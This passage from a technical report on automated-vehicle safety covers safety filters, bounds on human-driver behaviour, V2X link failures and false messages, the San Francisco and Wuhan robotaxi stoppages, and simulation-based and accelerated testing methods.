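The guarantee also requires all vehicles to cooperate and to exchange their states and routes over reliable, delay-free links. It applies to a simplified model of each car's motion, checked every tenth of a second. The filter kept clearances of only 10 cm between vehicles and 2 cm from the lane boundary. At 50 km/h, a car covers 10 cm in 7 ms, less than half the 5G round-trip time that Rico measured. Qu and colleagues' corrected positions were still wrong by half a metre on average. A real system would need larger clearances, which would reduce the time saved.

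### Bounding what a human driver might do

A filter for mixed traffic cannot assume that the human-driven car will brake along its lane. It can instead keep the automated car out of the human-driven car's reachable set, which is everywhere that car could go. If a driver may speed up or brake at 5 m/s², the car's position along the road after two seconds is uncertain by ½ × 5 × 2² = 10 m in either direction. After four seconds, the uncertainty is 40 m in either direction. If the software must avoid an 80 m stretch of road for every nearby car, few merges remain possible.

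Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, learn narrower limits for each driver by watching how that person drives. Their planner first assumes accelerations of at most 0.2 m/s² along the road and 0.1 m/s² across it, which leaves a position uncertainty of only 1.6 m and 0.8 m, respectively, after four seconds. It widens these limits if the driver exceeds them. The planner also computes an efficient path based on the most likely forecast and a backup path that stays clear of the driver's whole reachable set. Both paths begin the same way, so the car can switch to the backup if necessary.

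In simulation, the three ways of treating human drivers gave these results:

| Assumption about human drivers | Runs with a collision | Smallest gap | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They follow one predicted path | 27% | 0.31 m | 19.9 m/s |
| They may do anything physically possible | 0% | 6.53 m | 15.8 m/s |
| They stay within learned limits | 0% | 1.48 m | 19.3 m/s |

Planning for the physical worst case made the car 18 per cent slower than planning with learned limits. However, the learned limits only describe what a driver has done so far. A driver who swerves after a minute of gentle driving exceeds them, and the planner widens them only afterwards. Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee depends on the learned limits, and for routine driving their proof requires these limits to stay unchanged for longer than the four-second planning horizon. The test may also have had only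 11 runs, since the exact collision rate was 27.27 per cent, or 3 in 11. A planner that collides in one run in five would still have a 9 per cent chance of completing 11 runs without a collision.

Another way to shrink the reachable set is to assume that other road users obey traffic rules. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) describes a planner for roads with blocked views that carries out an optimistic plan only if a safe fallback will still exist one step later, whatever other road users do within the rules. If it finds no such plan, the car follows the fallback from the previous step. The smaller set rules out far fewer manoeuvres, but it doesn't include a driver who runs a red light.

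A filter can also take other drivers' reactions into account. *Interaction-Aware Predictive Environmental Control Barrier Function for Emergency Lane Change* (Quan, Falcone and Sjöberg, 2026) predicts how surrounding drivers will respond to the automated car and includes that response in the barrier condition. It treats the error in the driver model as a disturbance of limited size and estimates it while the car is driving. This permits lane changes that a filter would reject if it did not account for drivers making room, but it also makes safety depend partly on the other driver noticing the car in time.

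### Bounding human behaviour by probability

Engineers can accept a small, stated chance that a person does something the filter did not allow for, instead of setting a hard limit. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) adds an extra margin to the barrier condition and sets its size from recorded errors. In simplified form, the filter predicts a safety value for 1,000 recorded moments, and engineers compare each prediction with what people then did. If the filter overestimated the value by more than 0.8 m in 50 cases, an extra margin of 0.8 m would have been enough in 95 per cent of the 1,000 moments. The actual method also accounts for the relation between successive moments and makes the margin larger when people are hard to predict.

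This method ties the filter's caution to how often its forecasts have been wrong, unlike the entropy measure in Cheng and colleagues' planner. It also does not assume that errors follow a normal distribution. In simulations with pedestrians, it reduced collisions compared with other methods. The behaviour models came from real pedestrian data, so it is unknown how much the method would help among cars at motorway speeds.

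The guarantee applies to each time step separately, so the chance of at least one violation is higher over a whole manoeuvre. A ten-second merge has 100 steps of 0.1 s. If each step had an independent 1 per cent chance of breaking the condition, the car would complete the merge without a violation only 37 per cent of the time. At 0.01 per cent per step, it would do so 99 per cent of the time. Real errors come in clusters, and breaking the condition does not necessarily cause a collision, but a developer should still work out the chance for a whole manoeuvre before choosing the figure per step. The recorded errors must also come from traffic similar to that in which the car will drive. If drivers in a new city leave smaller gaps, or local drivers learn that the car always yields, the old margin no longer has its stated reliability.

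### Caution, blocked traffic and remaining risk

A filter that assumes worst-case behavior from every road user can bring traffic to a halt. If every car in a lane at 20 m/s were 4.5 m long and kept the RSS distance of 40.4 m, the lane would carry about 1,600 vehicles an hour. Assuming that the car ahead brakes at no more than 6 m/s² raises that to about 1,970, while assuming that it could stop instantly lowers it to about 1,030. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the instant-stop case to explain why the model cannot simply assume unlimited braking.

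Merging shows the problem more clearly. Suppose a car on the ramp must keep 40.4 m from the car in front and 56.5 m from the human driver behind, to allow for a one-second response. Including its own length, it needs a gap of 101 m. At 1,800 vehicles an hour and 20 m/s, cars are on average 40 m apart, front to front, so the car might wait a long time at the end of the ramp. Human drivers behind it would then come upon a stationary car where they expect an accelerating one.

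Less cautious assumptions leave more risk. Suppose a follower keeps a 32.0 m gap, calculated for a leader that brakes at no more than 6 m/s², but the leader brakes at 8 m/s². If the follower performs only as well as the formula assumes, it hits the stopped leader at 8.2 m/s (about 29 km/h). In practice it might brake harder than the assumed 4 m/s² and avoid the crash, but the safety proof no longer applies.

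No single set of RSS values suits all conditions. According to calibration studies cited in *VLM-CASE* (2026), values that match average human driving can be too lax in bad weather and too cautious in good weather. Adjusting them to the conditions helps if the car can recognise those conditions. The grip tests show how much can go wrong when it can't.

A strict distance rule can also shift danger to the car behind. A gap of 40.4 m at 20 m/s leaves room for other drivers to cut in. If one cuts in at the same speed, 18 m ahead, RSS requires the automated car, after its response time, to brake at 4 m/s² for about a second, slowing to roughly 16 m/s. A human driver following closely has to react to that braking. A filter that rebuilt the gap over several seconds would let the car brake more gently, but the car would remain too close to stop in time for longer if the new leader braked hard.

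With RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for a car that never causes a crash and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. RSS does not guarantee that the car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent its neighbours from hitting it. They point out that avoiding every such situation would mean staying parked. Krasowski and colleagues call the general approach legal safety because it does not count unavoidable collisions caused by others as failures of the filter. These collisions still injure people and appear in crash statistics.

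The definition of a reasonable mistake is therefore partly a public decision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the braking and response values. Traffic recordings can help them choose by showing how often lead vehicles brake harder than 6 or 8 m/s² and how close the following cars are when they do.

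## Preparing for lost connections and false messages

The Backup-Horizon filter assumes reliable, delay-free links. Cars in a platoon can follow closely only because each receives a radio message as soon as another brakes. But links fail mid-manoeuvre, and a message that arrives on time can still be wrong. Engineers have to plan for both problems, including the case where hundreds of cars lose the same service at once.

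### From stale data to a safe stop

A car's software must first notice that its information is out of date. *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (Dehler, Schumann and colleagues, 2026) sets a maximum delay for each message and a maximum time between messages for any service that a car receives from a remote computer. The car needs both limits because it can measure a message's delay only after the message arrives. If messages stop arriving, the car can detect the problem only from the time since the last one.

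If the service breaks either limit, the car stops using it and restarts its own version of the same function. A timer then blocks the remote service for a while, so a link that fails every few seconds doesn't make the car switch back and forth. Dehler and colleagues treat fully local driving as the safest configuration, but that holds only if the car's own software can handle every situation it may meet.

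For a car that cooperates with others, the whole procedure could run as follows:

1. Check the age of each sender's latest data and mark it as stale once it passes a set limit.
2. Stop using stale data, and cancel any plan that depends on it. A gap that a silent car agreed to open may not be there.
3. Widen the following gap to one that the onboard sensors can support.
4. Continue on those sensors, more slowly where a roadside unit had been covering a blind spot.
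5. If the car can't continue safely, leave the traffic lane and stop.

The car can also stop relying on other vehicles' messages in stages. *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control for Connected Autonomous Vehicles by Factoring Communication-Related Constraints* (2018) describes a car that receives messages from the two vehicles ahead. If one of them stops sending, the car switches to a controller that needs only the other's messages. If both stop, it falls back to ordinary adaptive cruise control, using the distance and relative speed that its own sensors measure.

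The software must also distinguish missing data from real values. *An Extendable Maneuver Management Framework with Fault-Tolerant Mechanism for Vehicle Platoon Control* (2022) simulated a platoon in which the third vehicle's radio failed after 20 s. With fault detection, the vehicles behind switched to adaptive cruise control and the gaps grew. In a run without fault detection, all the data from the third vehicle turned to zero. A controller that accepts a zero speed as a measurement will react as if the car had suddenly stopped.

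### Opening the gaps in a platoon

In an illustrative example, a platoon is travelling at 25 m/s with time gaps of 0.6 s, or 15 m, when its radio link fails. The cars now depend on their own sensors, for which the designer wants a gap of 1.4 s, or 35 m. Opening the extra 20 m takes 10 s at a relative speed of 2 m/s, or 12 s if the follower slows down and speeds back up at 1 m/s².

Throughout that time, the follower must be able to avoid a collision if the car ahead brakes hard. If both cars brake equally hard, 15 m is enough as long as the follower starts braking within 0.6 s. The result changes if the follower's brakes are weaker, for example if the leader brakes at 6 m/s² while the follower takes 0.5 s to respond and then manages only 5 m/s².

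| Time since the follower began to slow | Follower's speed | Actual gap | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m/s | 15.0 m | 22.9 m |
| 1 s | 24 m/s | 15.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 2 s | 23 m/s | 17.0 m | 12.3 m |
| 12 s | 25 m/s | 35.0 m | 22.9 m |

The follower is in danger for a little over a second, plus however long its software takes to detect that the link has failed. Slowing by 2 m/s removes most of the danger long before the gap has fully opened. But cars with these brakes should not have been only 15 m apart. The designer could set the gap at 23 m from the start, or put the car with the weaker brakes in front.

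A longer platoon also endangers the traffic behind it. If five followers open their gaps at once, each must drive 2 m/s slower than the car ahead, so the last one slows from 25 to 15 m/s. A human driver approaching at 25 m/s closes on it at 10 m/s. If the last car instead slows by only 2 m/s, opening all five gaps takes 50 s. *Incentive-based Platoon Formation* (2024) notes that an abrupt fallback may reduce safety in dense platoons and refers to schemes that change the controller gradually.

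### Why a stop in a live lane can be dangerous

A stationary car can't run into anyone, but it is an obstacle for other drivers. A driver at 25 m/s who takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 90 m to stop. That driver may not see the stopped car in time if it is just past a bend or hidden by a lorry that swerves at the last moment. The car may also block an ambulance, or leave its passengers on a road where it is unsafe to get out.

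The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith wants the SAE standard to set a minimum requirement for what counts as a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car that pauses in an active lane to await remote help, where a human driver would not, is arguably better classified as Level 3 than Level 4. Stopping in the lane may still be the least bad choice after a steering or brake failure. But a car that has lost only its data link can still sense its surroundings, steer and brake, so it can usually reach a shoulder or side street. To do so, it needs a stored map of stopping places and permission to use them without further approval.

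### Authentic messages and true ones

A connected vehicle signs its V2X messages with a secret key and attaches a certificate from a trusted authority. The receiver uses the certificate to check the signature, which confirms that an authorised device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way. The signature doesn't show that the content is true. A car with a misaligned lidar, or one whose software an attacker controls, can send wrong positions under a valid signature. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Misbehavior Detection Under Partially Observable V2X Data* (Sedar and Kalalas, 2026) therefore treats a message's correctness and its authentication as separate problems.

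A plausibility check tests whether a message is consistent with physics, the map and the sender's earlier messages. If a car reports a speed of 20 m/s but its reported position moves 5 m in a tenth of a second, the positions imply 50 m/s and at least one value is wrong. Such checks catch crude errors but not false messages about a nonexistent car that moves realistically.

Onboard sensors provide a stronger check wherever they have a clear view. Dehler and colleagues compare the tracks a car receives with its own detections and treat a track with no detection nearby as suspect. Objects missing from the received tracks are harder to find, because a detection without a matching track may be sensor noise. To catch these, their framework checks the car's planned path. The car stops using the remote tracks if the path runs through a detection or through a space that its own grid map shows as occupied.

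Cooperation helps most with hazards that onboard sensors can't detect, such as a car hidden behind a building, but those sensors can't check reports about them either. A car that receives a warning of a hidden hazard can slow down while it waits for confirmation, losing little time. However, its sensors can't reveal that a message has left out a hidden hazard. The car should therefore never treat the absence of a report as proof that a road is clear, and should approach a blind junction at a speed that is safe using its own sensors alone. This gives up some of the time that cooperation could save, but keeps the benefit of the warnings.

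Misbehaviour detection looks for suspicious patterns across many messages. Sedar and Kalalas used reinforcement learning to train a detector on a public dataset of labelled messages, some with false positions, false speeds or deliberate delays. With 20 per cent of the values missing at random, it classified 82 per cent of samples correctly for senders that kept repeating one fixed position, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.88. The detector did better than a standard classifier under natural data loss, but attackers who exploited those gaps could often evade it.

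Well over half of the samples in that test must have been false messages, because otherwise an accuracy of 82 per cent and an F1 score of 0.88 could not occur together. On a real road nearly all senders are honest, so a much larger share of the alarms would be false, as happens when lane changes are rare.

A car that detects suspicious messages can ignore the sender at once. To protect other vehicles, it can also report the sender to a misbehaviour authority. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) discusses earlier work that uses this approach. If the authority finds the reports convincing, it can remove the sender's certificate, either by publishing a list of certificates to reject or by refusing to renew one that will soon expire. Both methods take time. If certificates last a week and the authority only refuses renewal, a faulty car could keep sending validly signed messages for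 up to a week. A car that is offline will also miss updates to the rejection list. The authority should require evidence from several independent vehicles, because otherwise one car sending false reports could get a reliable one excluded.

### One false object among many true ones

Many defences give each sender a trust score based on how often other vehicles confirm its reports. If a car reports 20 objects in every frame and falsifies one of them, a score pooled over all its reports settles near 95 per cent, however long the receiver watches. The falsified object may still be the one that matters for safety. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated left turn in which hiding a single oncoming vehicle from the turning car led to a collision.

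Their defence, SABER, keeps a separate record for each sender's reports about each nearby object. It first screens for errors that persist, using a running total:

$$S_t = \max\{0,\; S_{t-1} + \ell_t\}$$

An error adds log(*p*₁/*p*₀) to the total, and a correct report adds log((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)), which is negative. *p*₀ is the normal error rate, and *p*₁ is the higher rate that the screen should detect. If *p*₀ is 10 per cent and *p*₁ is 50 per cent, each error adds 1.61 and each correct report subtracts 0.59. Three errors in a row add 4.8, while correct reports soon cancel an occasional error.

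If the total passes a threshold, SABER gives that sender and object their own trust score,

$$B = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

where α is the evidence for the sender's reliability on that object and β the evidence against it. Starting from α = 9 and β = 1, ten contradictions with a weight of one each lower the score from 0.90 to 0.45. The sender's overall trust can't exceed its lowest score for any object under assessment, so 19 accurate reports no longer hide the false one. A contradiction weighs more when the other vehicles' evidence is strong, and nothing when that evidence is evenly balanced.

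Liu and colleagues tested SABER on OPV2V, a simulated dataset. Against attacks that insert nonexistent objects through shared network features, SABER had a lower false-alarm rate than ROBOSAC, an earlier defence, and a detection rate up to 96.4 percentage points higher. A detection counted if the sender's trust was below the threshold when the attack ended, but a real car might already have turned by then. Liu and colleagues also assumed a single attacker and excluded senders that falsely declare an object to be outside their view.

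*All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) evaluates another defence in tests where attackers make up 20 to 80 per cent of the vehicles. It lists an "ID rate" of 100 per cent in every test and an "MC rate" of zero in all but the test with 40 per cent attackers, where it is 6 per cent. These appear to be the shares of attackers identified and of honest vehicles misclassified. A false-alarm rate of 6 per cent would be high on a public road. If one sender in 1,000 were an attacker and the system caught every attacker but also flagged 6 per cent of honest senders, fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged senders would be attackers. Such a flag may justify giving a message less weight for a few seconds, but not removing a certificate.

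### Failures that stop many cars at once

Suppose each of 1,000 robotaxis stalls for six minutes once every 100 hours. If the stalls are independent, about one car is stalled at any time on average, and a small crew can deal with it. If a shared fault instead stalls all 1,000 together for six minutes every 100 hours, the average number of stalled cars is the same, but no city has enough crews to move them all at once.

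Cars in one fleet share a mobile network, a map, driving software, a remote-assistance centre and the operator's servers. *Safeguarding Connected Autonomous Vehicle Communication* (Aledhari, Razzak and colleagues, 2025) cites an industry report that lists servers among the most common routes for attacks on connected vehicles. A second mobile operator is a good backup if the first one's equipment fails, but a power cut can disable both.

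Operators can limit the damage from a bad software update by releasing it in stages. Suppose an update causes a stall once in 1,000 hours of driving, and the operator first installs it on 30 cars that each drive ten hours a day. The chance of seeing at least one stall is 26 per cent after a day and 88 per cent after a week. Ordinary map changes can follow the same schedule, but news of a road closure has to reach every car quickly, so each car must check it with its own sensors.

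### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo (2026) reported to state regulators that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that they may cross, then wait for the answer. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose well above normal and answers took longer. Waymo suspended the service almost an hour later.

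A remote-assistance centre can fall behind quickly. For example, 70 agents who each need 30 seconds per request can answer 140 requests a minute. If 200 requests arrive every minute, 300 cars are waiting after five minutes, and the last of them will wait more than two minutes for an answer.

Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, not all of them at dark signals. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals, which is consistent with the remaining 4 per cent. It also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but this is probably the number of stops, since only 829 cars were in the area. At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

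The evidence points mainly to overloaded remote assistance, though lost connections may have contributed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out cellular networks. In its filing, Waymo attributes the slow answers to the surge in requests and does not mention connectivity. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could generally handle the junctions themselves. Philip Koopman, an expert on automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

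Waymo has since added a warning for sudden rises in such requests. It can also alert its whole fleet to a regional power cut so that cars cross dark junctions without sending a request, as ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports. This reduces the load on the agents, but only if the instruction reaches the cars. A car that passes several dark signals after losing its link should be able to infer a power cut and apply the same rule.

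Other stoppages had causes that a better radio link would not have fixed. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco in July 2026. Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that the company paused service there in November after several cars got stuck on flooded streets.

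### The Wuhan stoppage

The stoppage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 is a more likely case of lost connection. A traffic police officer quoted by Reuters (2026) said it affected at least 100 robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a Baidu service. Many stopped in the middle of the road. Police reported no injuries, but Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, describes videos of other vehicles running into the stopped cars. One passenger's 20-minute trip took nearly two hours after the car halted on an elevated ring road. About half an hour into the delay, an automated message in the car gave the cause as a "network issue".

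Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that a communication failure between the cars and their backend was more likely than a fault in the driving software. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) goes further, stating that the lost link triggered a minimal-risk routine that stopped the cars where they were. The police cited only a "system failure". Apollo Go resumed limited service in outlying districts in August but had still not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

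If the unofficial account is right, the network failure alone does not explain the collisions. The cars still had working sensors and brakes, and a rule that sent them to the roadside would have kept most of them out of traffic. China suspended new permits for automated vehicles a few weeks after the stoppage (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*) and had resumed them by late July. A June draft of its mandatory safety standard required a car to respond sensibly using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails (凤凰网科技). The final standard also covers remote assistance and takes effect on 1 July 2027 (TechNode, 2026, *China makes mandatory L3/L4 autonomous-driving standard public*).

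## Testing in simulation and on test tracks

The tracker, the policy, the safety filter and the rule that sends a disconnected car to the roadside all have to work before hundreds of cars depend on them. Developers test in stages, starting with cheap tests they can repeat thousands of times and finishing on public roads with a person ready to take over.

| Stage | What is real | Faults it can reveal | Main weakness |
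|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded data | Sensor data and recorded traffic | Missed objects, broken tracks, poor forecasts | Other drivers cannot respond |
| Interactive simulation | The driving software | Bad choices when others react, rare conflicts | Simulated drivers may behave unlike people |
| Hardware and network in the loop | The car's computer and radios | Missed deadlines, late or lost messages | Traffic is still simulated |
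| Test track | The whole car | Long braking distances, slow actuators, poor grip | Few encounters, all staged |
| Supervised road driving | Everything, including human drivers | Local habits and situations nobody planned for | Severe events are rare, and the supervisor prevents some of them |

When engineers find a fault in a late stage of testing, they should add a test for it to an earlier stage. For example, if a car brakes late on the track because its computer took 300 ms to process a crowded scene, engineers can save that scene and run it on the same computer in the laboratory after every software change.

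For network tests, researchers can replay measured delays, such as those from Tongji University, in their original order. Drawing each delay at random from the same records would preserve the average but break up the runs of late messages that cause most of the trouble.

Road tests need similar follow-up. If the supervising driver brakes two seconds before a possible collision, nobody sees what the car would have done, so engineers have to estimate it in simulation.

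### Why replay breaks down

nuPlan, a widely used planning benchmark, has a non-reactive mode and a reactive one. In the non-reactive mode, as *Flow Matching-Based Autonomous Driving Planning with Advanced Interactive Behavior Modeling* (2025) explains, the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does.

Suppose the recorded car held 25 m/s with a human driver 20 m behind at the same speed. The tested car takes its place and slows at 2 m/s² for three seconds to make room for a car merging from a ramp. The replayed follower stays at 25 m/s and hits the tested car 4.8 s after that car began to slow. A real driver would almost certainly have eased off, so the collision is an artefact of the test.

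Replay can also hide a fault. If the recorded car merged firmly and a motorway driver braked to let it in, the replayed driver will brake at the same moment even if the tested car hesitates. The merge succeeds, although a real driver might have closed the gap.

Replay is therefore reliable only while the tested car stays close to the recorded one. In the slowing example, the two are 1 m apart after one second. One second is long enough to check detection and tracking, but too short to judge a merge. Scoring the planned path against the recorded one doesn't solve the problem. Rahmani and colleagues find mounting evidence that such scores correlate poorly with how well a model performs once it has to interact.

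### Building simulated drivers

nuPlan's reactive mode moves the surrounding vehicles with the Intelligent Driver Model, which can make them react unnaturally. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *nuPlan-R*, replaced them with drivers generated by a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into plausible paths in small steps. Their simulated drivers behaved more realistically and varied more from one another.

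Rahmani and colleagues describe several other ways to model a human driver. A network can imitate recordings of human driving, or it can be trained by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departing from what people did. Some networks accept settings that let a test engineer make the simulated driver tailgate or hesitate when merging. Extreme settings can push a network beyond its training data and produce behaviour that no person would show.

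Models from psychology are useful for simulating drivers' errors and delays. In a drift-diffusion model, a driver gathers noisy evidence until it reaches the limit for one of two choices, such as "take the gap" or "wait". This produces a range of response times, including rare late ones, which matter more for safety than the average. In the earlier cut-in example, a driver who took 2 s to react hit the merging car. If 2 per cent of real drivers take that long, one such cut-in in 50 ends in a collision, but a simulator whose drivers all react within 1.5 s would show no collisions.

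All the methods that learn from recordings share a weakness that Rahmani and colleagues call the causality gap. The recordings show how drivers responded to one course of events, but a test depends on how they would have responded to another. No large-scale data yet exist on how people adapt over time to automated cars at different penetration rates.

### Checking rare conflicts as well as average flow

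The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is a common check on simulated drivers. Each entry simulates a recorded scene 32 times, and the scoring software calculates how probable the real outcome was, given the spread of simulated ones. It does this for nine measures, including speed, acceleration, time to collision and distance to the road edge, and typically gives collisions and road departures double weight. The challenge is a good test of whether simulated traffic looks like recorded traffic, but it can't show whether simulated drivers would respond correctly to a car that behaves differently from the one in the recording. To test that, engineers need data from cars that deliberately vary their behaviour, for example by randomly changing the gap, as suggested earlier.

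For a motorway merge, a simulator should match real traffic on two sets of measures:

| | Average flow | Rare conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Car-following | Speeds and headways | Share of drivers whose time to collision falls below 1.5 s |
| Merging | Where on the ramp drivers change lane | Smallest accepted gaps, shortest post-encroachment times, hard braking by the driver behind |
| Whole road | Vehicles per hour, travel time | Crashes per million miles, by type and closing speed |

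The exiD dataset could supply many of the real values. Its drone recordings cover 69,000 vehicles at seven German motorway ramps over 16 hours. If one vehicle in 1,000 had a time to collision below 1.5 s, the recordings would contain about 69 such events, enough to estimate their frequency to within roughly 25%. The recordings are far too short to estimate a crash rate.

The standard drivers in SUMO can reproduce traffic flow, but they are useless for estimating crashes because they are designed never to crash. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the University of Michigan gave each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjusted how often each kind of error occurred until the mix of crash types matched real statistics.

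The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), reports 2.93 crashes per million miles in the simulated traffic, against 3.00 in Michigan's records. Because the team had tuned the drivers' errors to crash data, the close match mainly confirms that the tuning worked. The team had no real data for checking traffic density, speeds or waiting times at signals. Two inaccuracies could therefore cancel out, for example if the simulated roads were too empty and the drivers too inattentive. Tuning the model on some towns and predicting crashes in others would be a stronger check.

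### A test matrix for motorway merging

In this example, an automated car has to merge from a ramp, and a roadside unit sends it messages about vehicles without radios. Four factors with three settings each give 81 combinations, but the first nine rows below cover every pair of settings once. The tenth adds a complete loss of messages in traffic that relies heavily on them.

| Row | Human driver behind the gap | Connected automated vehicles | Message delay | Messages lost |
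|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yields after 1 s | 5% | 20 ms | None |
| 2 | Yields after 1 s | 30% | 100 ms | 10%, scattered |
| 3 | Yields after 1 s | 70% | 700 ms | 10%, in runs of ten |
| 4 | Yields after 2 s | 5% | 100 ms | 10%, in runs of ten |
| 5 | Yields after 2 s | 30% | 700 ms | None |
| 6 | Yields after 2 s | 70% | 20 ms | 10%, scattered |
| 7 | Speeds up | 5% | 700 ms | 10%, scattered |
| 8 | Speeds up | 30% | 20 ms | 10%, in runs of ten |
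| 9 | Speeds up | 70% | 100 ms | None |
| 10 | Speeds up | 70% | – | All |

Engineers could run 1,000 merges per row, with starting positions and speeds taken from exiD, and then repeat each row with the car's radios switched off. The thresholds here are illustrative, and a team should fix its own before the first run:

- The car has no collisions, except in merges where avoiding one would take harder braking than human drivers have ever managed in recordings.
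- Time to collision falls below 1.5 s no more often than it does for human drivers on the same ramps.
- The driver behind has to brake harder than 3 m/s² in at most 1 per cent of merges.
- At least 95 per cent of attempts end in a merge without the car stopping on the ramp.
- Conflicts are no more frequent with the radios on than with them off.

The car must meet every criterion in every row, so faster merges cannot make up for a collision. nuPlan's scoring similarly gives a run zero if the car collides or fails to make progress. A car that relies on stale messages and would be safer without them fails the last criterion.

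Liu and colleagues ran graded tests on Autoware, an open-source Level 4 driving system. For cut-ins, they took 11,701 real examples and calculated how hard a car would have to brake to avoid a collision in each. They compared this with how hard human drivers braked and sorted the situations into five levels of risk. They left out the trivial and impossible ones and chose 36 cases from the rest, sampling most densely at high risk. Autoware avoided a collision in all 36 but overreacted in 81 per cent, which could cause rear-end crashes on a busy road. Across all the tests, it passed 6 of the 14 skills. One of the skills it failed was merging into a roundabout, where it collided in 6.7 per cent of runs.

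The team ran each case only three times. A car that fails a case at random one time in five has a 51 per cent chance of passing all three runs. The method's 95 per cent confidence level also depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will pass similar ones.

A test matrix is good at finding faults but poor at estimating a crash rate, because real drivers don't divide equally into three types and 10,000 merges are too few. A car that averaged one collision per 10,000 merges would still have a 37 per cent chance of completing all of them without a collision.

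### Accelerated testing

Accelerated testing makes dangerous events more common in the simulator, then corrects for having done so. The method is called importance sampling. If *P*(*x*) is the probability of a sequence of events *x* in normal traffic and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the test, the crash rate is

$$\hat{P}(\text{crash}) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where *I* is 1 if test *i* ends in a crash and 0 otherwise.

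Suppose a dangerous cut-in occurs in one merge in 100,000, and the tested car crashes in a fifth of them. The simulator raises the frequency of these cut-ins to one in ten. In 1,000 simulated merges, there are about 100 dangerous cut-ins and 20 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.1 = 0.0001, so the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or two crashes per million merges. Ordinary simulation would need about ten million merges to produce the same 20 crashes.

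The correction works only if the test can produce every kind of crash that normal traffic can, because it cannot reweight a crash that never occurs in the test. The probabilities assumed for normal traffic also have to be right. If dangerous cut-ins are three times as common as assumed, the true crash rate is three times the estimate.

In a long drive with many vehicles, the weights for successive actions multiply together and can vary so widely that the estimate becomes useless. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, dealt with this by altering the behaviour of only the most dangerous nearby vehicle, and only at critical moments. A neural network sets the probability that this vehicle makes a hostile manoeuvre, while the other vehicles drive normally. The team trained the network only on moments when another vehicle's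 action could affect the chance of a crash, which in one experiment meant discarding 99.3 per cent of the time steps.

Feng and colleagues collected the training data with a fixed rule that kept a 1 per cent chance of a hostile manoeuvre. For comparison, they trained another network only on tests shaped by its own output. That network underestimated the crash rate because those tests left out some manoeuvres, and with them the crashes they could cause.

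The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

| Setting | Ordinary testing | Accelerated testing | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 times |
| Real car on a motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
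| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

To validate the method, the team also ran 234 million ordinary simulations of the 400 m motorway. Crashes occurred in 0.32 per cent of accelerated tests and 0.000016 per cent of ordinary ones. Once reweighted, the accelerated results matched the ordinary ones on crash rates, crash types, closing speeds and near misses, within the precision of the estimates. That precision is limited because the ordinary simulations produced only about 37 crashes, with a handful of each type.

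For the track tests, a real Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. Its computer received their positions by radio, with an average delay of 33 ms. The tests therefore covered planning, control and the car's physical response, but not its sensors' ability to detect other vehicles. The team simplified the simulated drivers because even the accelerated method would otherwise have needed around 10,000 laps, so the speed-ups from the track are not comparable with the other speed-ups.

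All five speed-ups are relative to testing in the same simulated traffic. The method reproduces that traffic's crash rate faster, along with any error in that rate. It varied only the vehicles and the road layout, not the weather or the state of the signals and signs.

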